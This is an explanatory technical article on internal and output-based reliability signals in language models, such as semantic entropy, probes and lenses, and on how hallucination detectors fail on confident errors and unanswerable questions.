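# Where Internal Signals of Reliability Fail in Language Models, and What the Failures Show About Fabrication

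## What are the reliability signals, and where in the model are they read?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by making that prediction over and over. The procedure is the same and the prose is just as fluent whether the answer is true or false, so a reader often cannot tell which it is. Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when it is false or when the supplied context does not support it. Invented content, such as a court case that never took place, is usually called fabrication.

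A reliability signal is any quantity, available while a language model runs, that is meant to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Such signals are possible because some of the numbers a model computes while answering tend to differ between right and wrong answers. One signal is the probability the model assigned to the words in its answer. Others come from vectors inside the network, or from asking the same question ten times and comparing the replies. With a dependable signal, a system could warn its user or decline to answer when an answer was likely to be wrong.

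### From question to answer

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. The model sometimes answered correctly with G12C and sometimes incorrectly with G12D, even though its instructions were identical.

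The model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that the blogger nostalgebraist analyzed in *interpreting GPT* (2020), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2, and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the first hidden state for that position.

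The hidden states then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the largest GPT-2. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, which is how anything about "Sotorasib" can reach the end of the question, where the answer has to start. At each position a head forms a query vector $q$, compares it with a key vector from every position up to that point (the columns of $K$), and turns the matches into weights:

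$$a = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{K^\top q}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in the query vector, and the softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of another set of vectors, the values, and outputs the result. The other kind of component, the feed-forward network, processes each position separately.

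Neither component overwrites the hidden state. Each adds an update to it:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta h^{(\ell)}_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. In a standard transformer, it is the only channel between layers and between positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole account of reliability signals on this fact.

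In the final readout, after the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies it by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. A decoding rule then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again. If "C" and "D" both have substantial probability at the deciding position, repeated runs with sampling will give both answers.

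### Uncertainty, confidence and correctness

Liang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty from lack of confidence, which people and much of the technical literature treat as the same. They define uncertainty as how widely the model's predictive state spreads over alternatives, and there is no true value to check it against. Confidence is a prediction that a particular answer is correct, so it can turn out to be right or wrong. Correctness is a property of the answer alone and depends on whether it matches the reference. Every method in this field uses some measure of spread, or some learned pattern, as a stand-in for confidence. The stand-in fails when a model produces a confident error, which is a wrong answer with high token probability, high agreement between samples, or both.

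Farquhar and colleagues call the Sotorasib case a confabulation, meaning an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, in that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They distinguish confabulations from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained a misconception, and from systematic failures of reasoning. Usage is not settled, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats "fabrication" as another name for confabulation in short question answering. But a model can invent a court case and repeat the same invention in every sample, which would be a fabrication that does not look arbitrary.

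### Signals in the output

Liang and colleagues sort signals by what each method measures. They list four possibilities, in the order the model computes them: the updates that single components add, the hidden states those updates sum to, the token distributions the readout produces from hidden states, and the meanings of the resulting answers. Most published methods use the last two, which require little or no access to the model's internals.

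Token probabilities are the cheapest. The largest probability in the next-token distribution can serve directly as a confidence score. Entropy measures the spread of the whole distribution:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and it comes to zero when one token has all the probability. For an answer $s$ of several tokens to a question $x$, the log-probabilities add up:

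$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Scoring an answer by the joint probability of its tokens penalizes long answers, whether or not they are true. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, and ten such tokens have a joint probability of about 0.35. The common remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues do this, but they acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification despite some empirical success.

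A deeper difficulty is that a token distribution can be wide even when the content is fixed, because a model can word the same answer in different ways. For example, "KRAS G12C" and "It targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" split the probability between them, although they give the same answer. Liang and colleagues sampled repeated answers to trivia questions from three models, and on 59 to 67 percent of the questions, some samples had the same meaning but different wording.

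Some methods therefore compare the meanings of answers. The simplest method samples several answers to one question and checks how far they support each other. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this using only the sampled text, so it works even on a model that exposes no probabilities. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey of the wider field, describes the shift to comparing meanings as extending an old idea, disagreement within an ensemble of models, from a fixed set of labels to a space of meanings.

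Semantic entropy puts a number on that disagreement. In the version of Farquhar and colleagues, the model first generates ten answers at temperature 1. A second model then groups them: two answers go into the same cluster only if each entails the other, given the question. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the entropy runs over clusters instead of tokens:

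$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete variant replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with the share of samples in cluster $c$. It performed about as well in their tests.

Suppose that ten answers to the Sotorasib question split into six for G12C, three for G12D and one for some other protein. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete semantic entropy is

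$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when natural logarithms are used. Suppose that all ten answers are G12D, which is wrong. They form one cluster with a share of 1, so the entropy is zero. This is the best possible score, even though every answer is wrong, because semantic entropy only measures whether the answers vary.

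Another signal comes from asking the model about its own answer. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models of up to 52 billion parameters propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. Their score, P(True), is the probability that the model assigns to the "true" option. It improved when the prompt also showed several of the model's other sampled answers for comparison. A cruder method is to request a number. In *LLM Microscope* (2025), the model first answers in a word or phrase and is then told, in a second turn, to give its confidence as an integer from 0 to 100. P(True) is the probability of one chosen token, whereas a stated "90" is itself generated text, and Liang and colleagues note that such statements are often overconfident.

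### Signals inside the network

Further in, the usual instrument is a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a property of interest. The simplest is logistic regression:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The researcher collects questions, records the hidden state $h$ at some layer and token while the model answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Once fitted, the probe needs one pass through the model and no sampling. Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor called P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". It estimates from the question alone the probability that the model will answer correctly, and its training target is the share of correct answers among the model's own samples. They acknowledge that the predictor may have learned how hard a question is in general rather than what this particular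 model can answer. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on the hidden states of true and false statements, in a paper whose title claimed that a model's internal state "knows when it's lying".

Training labels can come from sources other than an answer key. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to predict semantic entropy, so that a single hidden state yields an estimate of what repeated sampling would have shown. Such a probe has the same blind spot as semantic entropy, at least by design, because ten identical wrong answers give it a training target of zero. A few methods use no labels, such as INSIDE, by Chen and colleagues, which measures how widely the hidden states of several sampled answers scatter. Most methods do rely on training. Of the 41 hidden-state methods that Liang and colleagues survey, 34 estimate something defined at the output, nearly always by training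 on it.

Hidden states also permit a different operation, which is to apply the final readout early. Nostalgebraist's logit lens takes the hidden state after a middle layer and treats it as if it were the last:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(\ell)})\big)$$

This is possible because every layer adds to the same running sum. In GPT-2, the lens's predictions looked like successive drafts. For a text that read "model with 175" and continued with "billion", the lens gave "million" at some earlier layers. The distribution often came close to its final form well before the last layer, but where the text called for repeating the word "plasma", the correct token became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

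The logit lens is misleading on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often just the input token. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured some vocabulary items so strongly that its average prediction differed from the model's average final output by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, a small model and one about 75 times its size from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits. This happens because layers do not all encode information in the same way. According to the project's documentation, *Tuned Lens*, the representations may be "rotated, shifted, or stretched from layer to layer".

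The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h^{(\ell)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h^{(\ell)} + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the two until the lens output is as close as possible to the model's final distribution. This target matters for studying errors, because a probe trained on labels of right and wrong may pick up patterns the model doesn't use. The tuned lens never receives such labels. It gives a best guess, from one layer, of what the model will output, whether true or false. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the directions in the hidden state that most influence the lens tend to have a large influence on the model's output. Both lenses produce token distributions, so they belong with the token probabilities in Liang and colleagues' scheme, though theirs come from an earlier layer.

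The remaining methods read the component updates, mostly through attention weights. The entropy of a head's weights, $-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$, is low when the head concentrates on one earlier token and high when it spreads over many. The lookback ratio of Chuang and colleagues compares a head's attention to the supplied context with its attention to the text generated so far, on the idea that attention shifts away from the context when an answer drifts from its source. RAUQ, from Vazhentsev and colleagues, selects particular heads and combines their attention to preceding tokens with the token probabilities. Attention weights are only part of a head's update, because they give how much the head takes from each position but not what it takes. Other methods therefore measure the updates themselves, for instance how large a change each layer makes to the residual stream.

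### How to score a signal

Researchers test a signal on questions with known answers, and they measure two separate things. The more common one is ranking, which is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. If two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.2, and two right answers have 0.5 and 0.1, there are four pairs to compare. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than both right ones, while the wrong answer at 0.2 scores higher than the right one at 0.1 but not the one at 0.5. Three of the four pairs are ordered correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.0.

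Calibration is the other. A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that it puts at 80 percent, about 80 percent are right. The expected calibration error sorts answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$ECE = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $n$ is the number of answers. A signal can do perfectly on one count and fail on the other. If a model gets 70 percent of its questions right, a detector that always outputs 0.7 has no calibration error at all and an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration depends on presentation too. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and noticeably worse once "none of the above" replaced one of the options. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 grade their signal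 against correctness, and 81 of those report ranking alone. A high AUROC in this literature is therefore seldom a licence to take the score as a probability.

### Does looking further in help?

The four objects form a chain, and each step loses information. The residual stream adds up the component updates, and different updates can give the same sum, just as 2 + 3 and 1 + 4 both make 5. The readout rescales the hidden state, which removes its original length, and the softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording. Anything that can be calculated from a later object can also be calculated from an earlier one, but the reverse is generally not true.

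Liang and colleagues derive from this a rule for choosing where to read a signal. A later point in the model is sufficient if the property of interest depends only on what survives to that point. But if two cases differ in the property and look identical there, no method that reads only that point can tell them apart. For example, a model can produce the same sentence from the supplied document or from what it absorbed in training, and distinguishing the two requires the updates of individual components.

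The ordering applies only when one signal is computed from the other, as the sum of the updates is computed from the whole set, or a readout from its hidden state. A single middle-layer vector does not determine the final answer, because later attention heads still bring in information from other positions. Nor does one final token distribution contain everything in a series of lens distributions across the layers, and *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats such a series as a separate level between the residual stream and the final logits. More generally, a signal that contains more information is not necessarily a better lie detector, because the information may be very hard to extract. The text of the question would rank first in the ordering, since it and the model's weights together determine all the other signals, but nobody would conclude that it is the best lie detector.

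Farquhar and colleagues compared several signals across 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for plain sequence entropy and 0.687 for a logistic-regression probe on the final hidden state. The probe did worse than semantic entropy even though the hidden state comes earlier in the chain and so, in principle, holds at least as much information. Its performance also dropped when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy needs no training, but it takes more computation because the model must generate ten answers for each one delivered.

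Liang and colleagues tested the ordering directly. They put 3,000 questions from each of three datasets to three models of seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B in its base and instruction-tuned versions, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TriviaQA and PopQA call for short factual answers, and MMLU is multiple choice. For every question they recorded a greedy answer and 20 samples. They then built four sets of features, each containing the one before. The first had eight numbers about meanings, semantic entropy among them. The second added ten statistics of the token probabilities, the third a compressed hidden state from layer 17, and the fourth a compressed summary of attention and of the size of each layer's update. A small probe learned to predict errors from each set. The resulting AUROCs, from the last point in the chain to the first, were these:

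| Dataset and model | Meanings | + token distributions | + hidden states | + component updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen instruct | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen base | 0.884 | 0.893 | 0.897 | 0.901 |
| TriviaQA, Llama instruct | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
| PopQA, Qwen instruct | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| PopQA, Qwen base | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
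| PopQA, Llama instruct | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| MMLU, Qwen instruct | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| MMLU, Qwen base | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.800 |
| MMLU, Llama instruct | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The numbers mostly rise slightly from left to right. The largest gain over meanings alone is 0.043, for the instruction-tuned Qwen on PopQA, and nearly all of it comes from adding the hidden states. The gains on MMLU are close to zero, as expected, because a one-letter answer has no wording to discard. Three entries fall slightly where the theory predicts a rise or no change. Each set contains all the features to its left, so a probe with unlimited data could always ignore the added ones. These dips therefore most likely come from fitting more features to a limited number of questions.

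The table also does not show that a hidden state alone would beat sampling, because the columns are nested and every one includes features from the 20 samples. The token-distribution column holds only ten summary statistics, so some of what the hidden states add may be information that the readout kept and the summaries dropped. A further test by Liang and colleagues suggests this. They split the hidden state into the directions that the unembedding matrix expresses strongly and the remainder, which it barely expresses (145 of 3,584 dimensions in the instruction-tuned Qwen). A probe on the remainder alone predicted correctness well, but it added almost nothing to a probe on the strongly expressed directions. The component column probably understates what the components contain, because its features pool all the heads.

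Ready-made signals mostly performed worse than these probes. Semantic entropy captured most of the useful information in the meaning features. A simplified version of RAUQ trailed the probes by the most. INSIDE, which measures how much the hidden states of sampled answers vary, did no better than chance on MMLU because those states were nearly identical.

Liang and colleagues then discarded the questions on which the model had assigned low probability to its answer, raising the cutoff step by step. Every probe's score fell, partly because of the measure used here. The area under the precision–recall curve has a chance level equal to the share of wrong answers, and that share shrinks as the cutoff rises. On the two open-ended datasets, however, the four points kept the same order at every cutoff and the gaps between them widened, so the hidden states helped most with confident errors.

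## How do researchers find the conditions under which a signal fails?

An AUROC averages over every pair of a right and a wrong answer in a test, so a signal can get a respectable score and still fail completely on a whole class of questions. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 easy questions wrong and 60 of 100 hard ones, and the signal depends only on whether a question is easy or hard. Of the 9,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the signal orders 5,400 correctly and 400 incorrectly, and it ties on the other 3,300. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.77. Within either the easy or the hard questions, however, it is 0.5, which is no better than chance, so the signal would not help someone who asks only hard questions.

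Real detectors show milder versions of this. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports a within-question AUROC, which compares only different answers to the same question. Many detectors give every answer to a question the same score, so their within-question AUROC is 0.5 whatever their pooled AUROC. HARP scores each answer separately, but its within-question AUROC was still noticeably lower than its pooled AUROC on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another dataset the two were close.

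A signal can also work less well on the answers that look safest. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three models of eight or nine billion parameters about 6,100 questions on company filings from the FinQA benchmark. Wang counted an answer as confident if eight resampled answers all agreed with it. Confident but wrong answers made up 19 percent of all answers from Qwen3-8B, 14 percent from Gemma-2-9B and 5 percent from Llama-3.1-8B. The best low-compute output signal had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.71 across the models when measured on all answers, but only between 0.55 and 0.62 on the confident ones. A probe on the hidden states fell less, from between 0.76 and 0.79 to between 0.70 and 0.77. However, a probe on a randomly initialized copy of Qwen reached 0.625 using only surface features of the text, so chance (0.5) is too low a baseline for the probe.

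### Splitting by a known property

The obvious way to find where a signal fails is to group questions by some property and score the signal in each group. The property must be measured independently of the signal. PopQA, for instance, includes page-view counts for the Wikipedia articles on its subjects, so researchers can separate well-known subjects from obscure ones without using the model.

Researchers can easily define a condition using the same signal they are testing. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) had no difficulty labels for their science questions, so they called a question hard if the model gave its chosen option a low probability. That probability was also the signal under test, so the hard group was bound to contain the uncertain answers. They acknowledge the problem, and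 they repeated the key experiment with difficulty scores from a different model.

Researchers can also use a separate test to sort errors. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked each question again in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If any variant produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. This is nearly the reverse of Farquhar and colleagues' usage, in which a confabulation is an answer that changes from sample to sample.

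Kim and colleagues compared seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave the highest average risk score, 0.61, to questions on which the model expressed doubt. Errors that no rewording fixed scored 0.54, and recoverable errors scored 0.43. The detectors differed widely, so this ordering is only approximate. When the instructions also allowed "I don't know", the unrecoverable errors fell from 36 percent of all errors to 4 percent, and the detectors missed half of those that remained. The labels also depend partly on chance. In the typical recoverable case, only 13 to 17 percent of the paraphrases worked, but one success is enough to count an error as recoverable, and every extra paraphrase is another chance to guess right. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of unrecoverable errors as an upper limit. Separating errors further, by whether the model drew on the question's subject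 at all, requires interventions inside the network.

### Changing one condition and keeping the question

Groups of questions usually differ in several ways at once. Questions about obscure people, for example, may also be worded differently or have longer answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) addresses this with three versions of each question. One has a single right answer. Another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the only proper response is to ask what the user means. Human annotators checked every question, leaving 539 matched triplets. The paper uses these to test 16 uncertainty methods on five models.

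The measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a signal that rejects answers at random and 1 for one that rejects the wrong answers first. Semantic entropy averaged 0.589 across the models on single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several valid answers, and 0.444 on a mixture of single-answer and ambiguous questions. Stated confidence fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262 with several valid answers. Every method's average fell, although on two models a minority of methods did slightly better with several valid answers.

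Because the questions match, the experiment also shows which way each change pushes the signal. If a question has $N$ equally good answers and the model knows them all, each gets a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty of

$$-\ln\frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

That comes to 0.69 nats for the two factions, even though the model isn't missing any knowledge. Ambiguity has the opposite effect, because the models nearly always settled on one reading and repeated it, so their uncertainty stayed low when they should have asked for clarification. The same decline appeared in a small check on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, which was limited to methods that don't need token probabilities.

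### Sorting errors by the signals they give off

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, starts from the detectors and asks which of them could have caught a given error. The scheme crosses two measurements. One is whether the model repeats the wrong answer when sampled again, and the other is how much confidence its token probabilities express. This gives four cells, whose initials make up the name:

| Cell | Answers across samples | Token confidence | Should flag it | Should miss it |
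|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Vary | High | Consistency, judge | Token probability |
| Entrenched | Agree | High | Judge with independent training | Consistency, token probability |
| Confabulation | Vary | Low | All three | None |
| Knotted | Agree | Low | Token probability, judge | Consistency |

A judge here is a language model prompted to grade an answer. It may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, so an Entrenched error calls for a judge with independent training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly matches checks to types of error, but it sorts errors by which step of a probabilistic account of inference went wrong. For confident, self-consistent errors, it recommends comparison with outside evidence.

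The cells need a cutoff on each axis. Chauhan uses Youden's J, the difference between the share of wrong answers that a threshold flags and the share of right answers that it flags by mistake:

$$J(\tau) = \mathrm{TPR}(\tau) - \mathrm{FPR}(\tau)$$

A threshold that flags 70 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones has a J of 0.5. The threshold with the highest J is chosen separately for each model and dataset, so "high" and "low" are relative. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the confidence axis was P(True) and its cutoff was 0.996, so an answer that the model rated 99 percent likely to be true counted as low confidence. On other datasets the axis was a different quantity, because each family was represented by whichever of its scorers had the highest AUROC on that dataset.

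When Chauhan fitted the thresholds on part of the data and applied them to the rest, the same cell remained the largest in 11 of 12 comparisons. With thresholds chosen to maximize the F1 score, another common criterion, it remained the largest in only 4. On datasets where most answers are wrong, F1 is highest when the detector flags everything, which puts every answer in the Confabulation cell.

The experiment covered three models (Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four datasets of about 500 questions each. Besides TriviaQA and PopQA there was HaluEval, which is curated to provoke hallucinations, and a set of unanswerable questions from SelfAware. Fifteen scorers competed: six based on consistency between samples, five on token probabilities and four judges. These are the AUROCs of the best scorer in each family, in the order consistency, token probability, judge:

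| Dataset | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.810 / 0.791 / 0.844 | 0.653 / 0.675 / 0.651 | 0.655 / 0.670 / 0.627 |
| HaluEval | 0.656 / 0.638 / 0.704 | 0.579 / 0.582 / 0.579 | 0.571 / 0.530 / 0.541 |
| PopQA | 0.666 / 0.695 / 0.770 | 0.774 / 0.802 / 0.744 | 0.787 / 0.686 / 0.728 |
| SelfAware | 0.587 / 0.502 / 0.578 | 0.499 / 0.483 / 0.528 | 0.499 / 0.510 / 0.528 |

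No family performs best in every setting. On TriviaQA, the best score drops from 0.844 on Llama-3-8B to 0.675 on GPT-4o, which Chauhan attributes to stronger models making more Entrenched errors. On PopQA, however, the best score rises from 0.770 to 0.802 between the same two models, so a stronger model does not always make detection harder.

All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) tested the confidence signals of some newer ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the screen, and GPT-5.4 nano had an AUROC of only 0.565. The models that passed had similar AUROCs, while the AUROCs of those that failed varied widely.

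### How much of the DECK evidence is independent?

Some of the predictions are true by definition. A consistency scorer misses Entrenched and Knotted errors because those cells consist of the errors it rated as consistent. Likewise, any error on which the consistency and token-probability scorers disagree must be Drift or Knotted. Chauhan acknowledges this about the disagreements and gives them little weight as evidence.

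The judges offer a real test, because their scores play no part in defining the cells. The figures reported for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with GPT-4o as the judge, are detailed enough to reconstruct how it did in each cell:

| Cell | Wrong answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 119 | 100 |
| Drift | 23 | 16 |
| Knotted | 28 | 17 |
| Entrenched | 35 | 4 |

The judge model caught well over half of the Drift and Knotted errors, as predicted. But it caught only 4 of the 35 Entrenched errors, the category where it was supposed to be the only remedy, even though it came from a different company than the model it graded. This is one model on one dataset, but it suggests that a second model often accepts errors that the first makes with high confidence.

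Results for the larger models are even less favorable. On PopQA, 70 percent of the disagreements between GPT-4o's consistency scorer and its judge fell in the Confabulation cell. By definition, the consistency scorer flags everything in that cell, so each of those disagreements is a wrong answer that the judge did not flag. This figure counts against the prediction that all three families flag such errors, though Chauhan reads it as support for the scheme.

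A further test uses labels that don't come from the detectors, such as the popularity of a question's subject. Questions about popular subjects should produce Entrenched answers, and questions about rare ones should produce Confabulation. The predicted cell usually held the most answers. However, the test sorted all answers, including correct ones, and a correct answer about a famous person is naturally consistent and confident. For GPT-4o and Gemini, results on the 45 questions about popular subjects did not differ detectably from results on questions about moderately popular subjects.

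SelfAware avoids most of that problem, because nearly all of the responses were wrong by the study's grading. The predicted cell, Entrenched, held 62 percent of Llama's responses and about 71 percent of GPT-4o's and Gemini's. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the study measured consistency by exact match, and every response scored zero because no resampled answer matched word for word. The threshold still classified all of them as consistent, so only the Llama figure is evidence of whether the answers repeat.

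DECK is most useful for measuring how many of a model's errors are consistent. A consistency check misses these errors by definition, so whether it is worth running depends on how common they are.

### Questions that have no answer

Chauhan calls the SelfAware result a universal blind spot of detectors that use only the output. By the study's grading, the three models fabricated answers to between 88 and 93 percent of the questions. On GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scorers fell below 0.5, and P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331 on SelfAware. Chauhan argues that output signals must fail here because they rely on variation, and a model that fabricates confidently and repeatably produces none.

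That argument does not fit a score of 0.331. A signal that far below chance separates right from wrong fairly well but in the wrong direction, and reversing it would give 0.669. This is likely because the right response to an unanswerable question is to admit ignorance, and GPT-4o's self-check rated those admissions as less likely to be true than its fabrications. Kim and colleagues found that detectors give their highest risk scores to expressed doubt, which is the correct behavior on SelfAware. At least part of the blind spot therefore comes from using a detector of hesitation on a task where hesitation is correct.

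The grading is noisy because it counted a response as correct if it contained a listed phrase such as "I don't know". A response that sensibly rejected the question's premise using other wording would count as a fabrication, and an invented answer containing a listed phrase could count as correct. Llama had only 36 correct responses out of 500, so for most scorers its scores are uncertain by at least about ±0.08.

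Llama's hidden states were available as well. A probe trained on TriviaQA and reading the last of the 32 layers scored 0.72 on held-out TriviaQA questions but 0.44 on SelfAware. That run used a compressed copy of the model, so Chauhan repeated it at full 16-bit precision and at four depths:

| Layer | AUROC on SelfAware | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.54–0.72 |
| 16 | 0.47 | 0.38–0.57 |
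| 24 | 0.61 | 0.51–0.71 |
| 32 | 0.43 | 0.33–0.52 |

Two intermediate layers kept a weak signal, but the layer exactly halfway up did not. After a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 remained distinguishable from chance, and only barely. The result is also hard to interpret, since a probe trained on trivia may fail on SelfAware only because it transfers badly between datasets. A probe trained on SelfAware itself could have shown whether poor transfer was the cause, but it had just 18 correct examples to learn from and stayed at chance.

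### Testing a threshold at an error rate someone would accept

The last procedure evaluates a signal by the decision it supports. In selective answering, a system gives its answer when the risk score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of questions that the system answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers. Plotting these two quantities at different thresholds gives a risk–coverage curve.

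Take ten answers, of which seven are right (R) and three wrong (W), and two signals that rank them from safest to riskiest:

- Signal A: W R R R R R R R W W
- Signal B: R R R R W R W W R R

Each signal orders 14 of the 21 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. Their selective risks are very different:

| Answers given | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 25% | 0% |
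| 6 | 17% | 17% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% |

A user who tolerates an error rate of 15 percent should choose A, which can answer eight of the questions. If the limit is 10 percent, A cannot answer any because its safest-looking answer is wrong, but B can still answer four.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of gap in practice. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on TriviaQA and two medical datasets. For each error limit between 5 and 30 percent, they chose the loosest threshold that met the limit on a calibration set, then measured the error rate on new questions. The target calibration error is the average difference between the limit and the measured rate.

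For Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and a correctness probe both had an AUROC of 0.752, but their target calibration errors were 0.215 and 0.074, respectively. For Ministral 8B on the biomedical dataset BioASQ, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of any method, 0.811, but the entropy-based signals could not bring the error rate below 15 percent without abstaining on almost everything. Combining semantic entropy with the probe brought the error rate below that, despite a slightly lower AUROC of 0.791.

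This happens because all the questions on which the ten samples agree have zero entropy and tie for the lowest risk score, so a threshold has to accept all of them or none. If 18 percent of the unanimous answers are wrong, no threshold is likely to achieve an error rate of 10 percent. In Wang's data, 23 percent of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers on FinQA were wrong, so a rule based on agreement alone could not have achieved a lower error rate than that. The probe can separate the tied questions because it gives them different scores.

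When no threshold meets the limit and the system abstains on every question, Phillips and colleagues set target calibration error to the model's overall error rate. A high value can therefore mean either that the system exceeded the limit or that it answered nothing, which is safe but useless. Adding a probe does not always help. For Qwen3 4B on BioASQ, it raised the target calibration error of semantic entropy from 0.197 to 0.389. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so single comparisons are rough.

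Coverage at a fixed error limit is easier to interpret. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports it for Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With average token log-probability as the signal, the model could answer 0.9 percent of the questions at a 10 percent error limit. Having the model verify its own answer raised that to 46.3 percent. But on TruthfulQA, self-verification did clearly worse than the sum of the token log-probabilities.

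With any signal of ordinary quality, a strict limit on errors means losing many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a signal with an AUROC of 0.71 and found that cutting the error rate from 25 to 5 percent required discarding 52 percent of the correct answers. The loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. These figures depend on how the scores are distributed, as signals A and B show.

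A threshold may also meet its limit on calibration data by luck. Conformal risk control guards against this by requiring an upper confidence bound on the error rate, not just the observed rate, to be below the limit. Certifying a 10 percent limit with 95 percent confidence requires 29 answers with no errors, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. A 1 percent limit requires 299.

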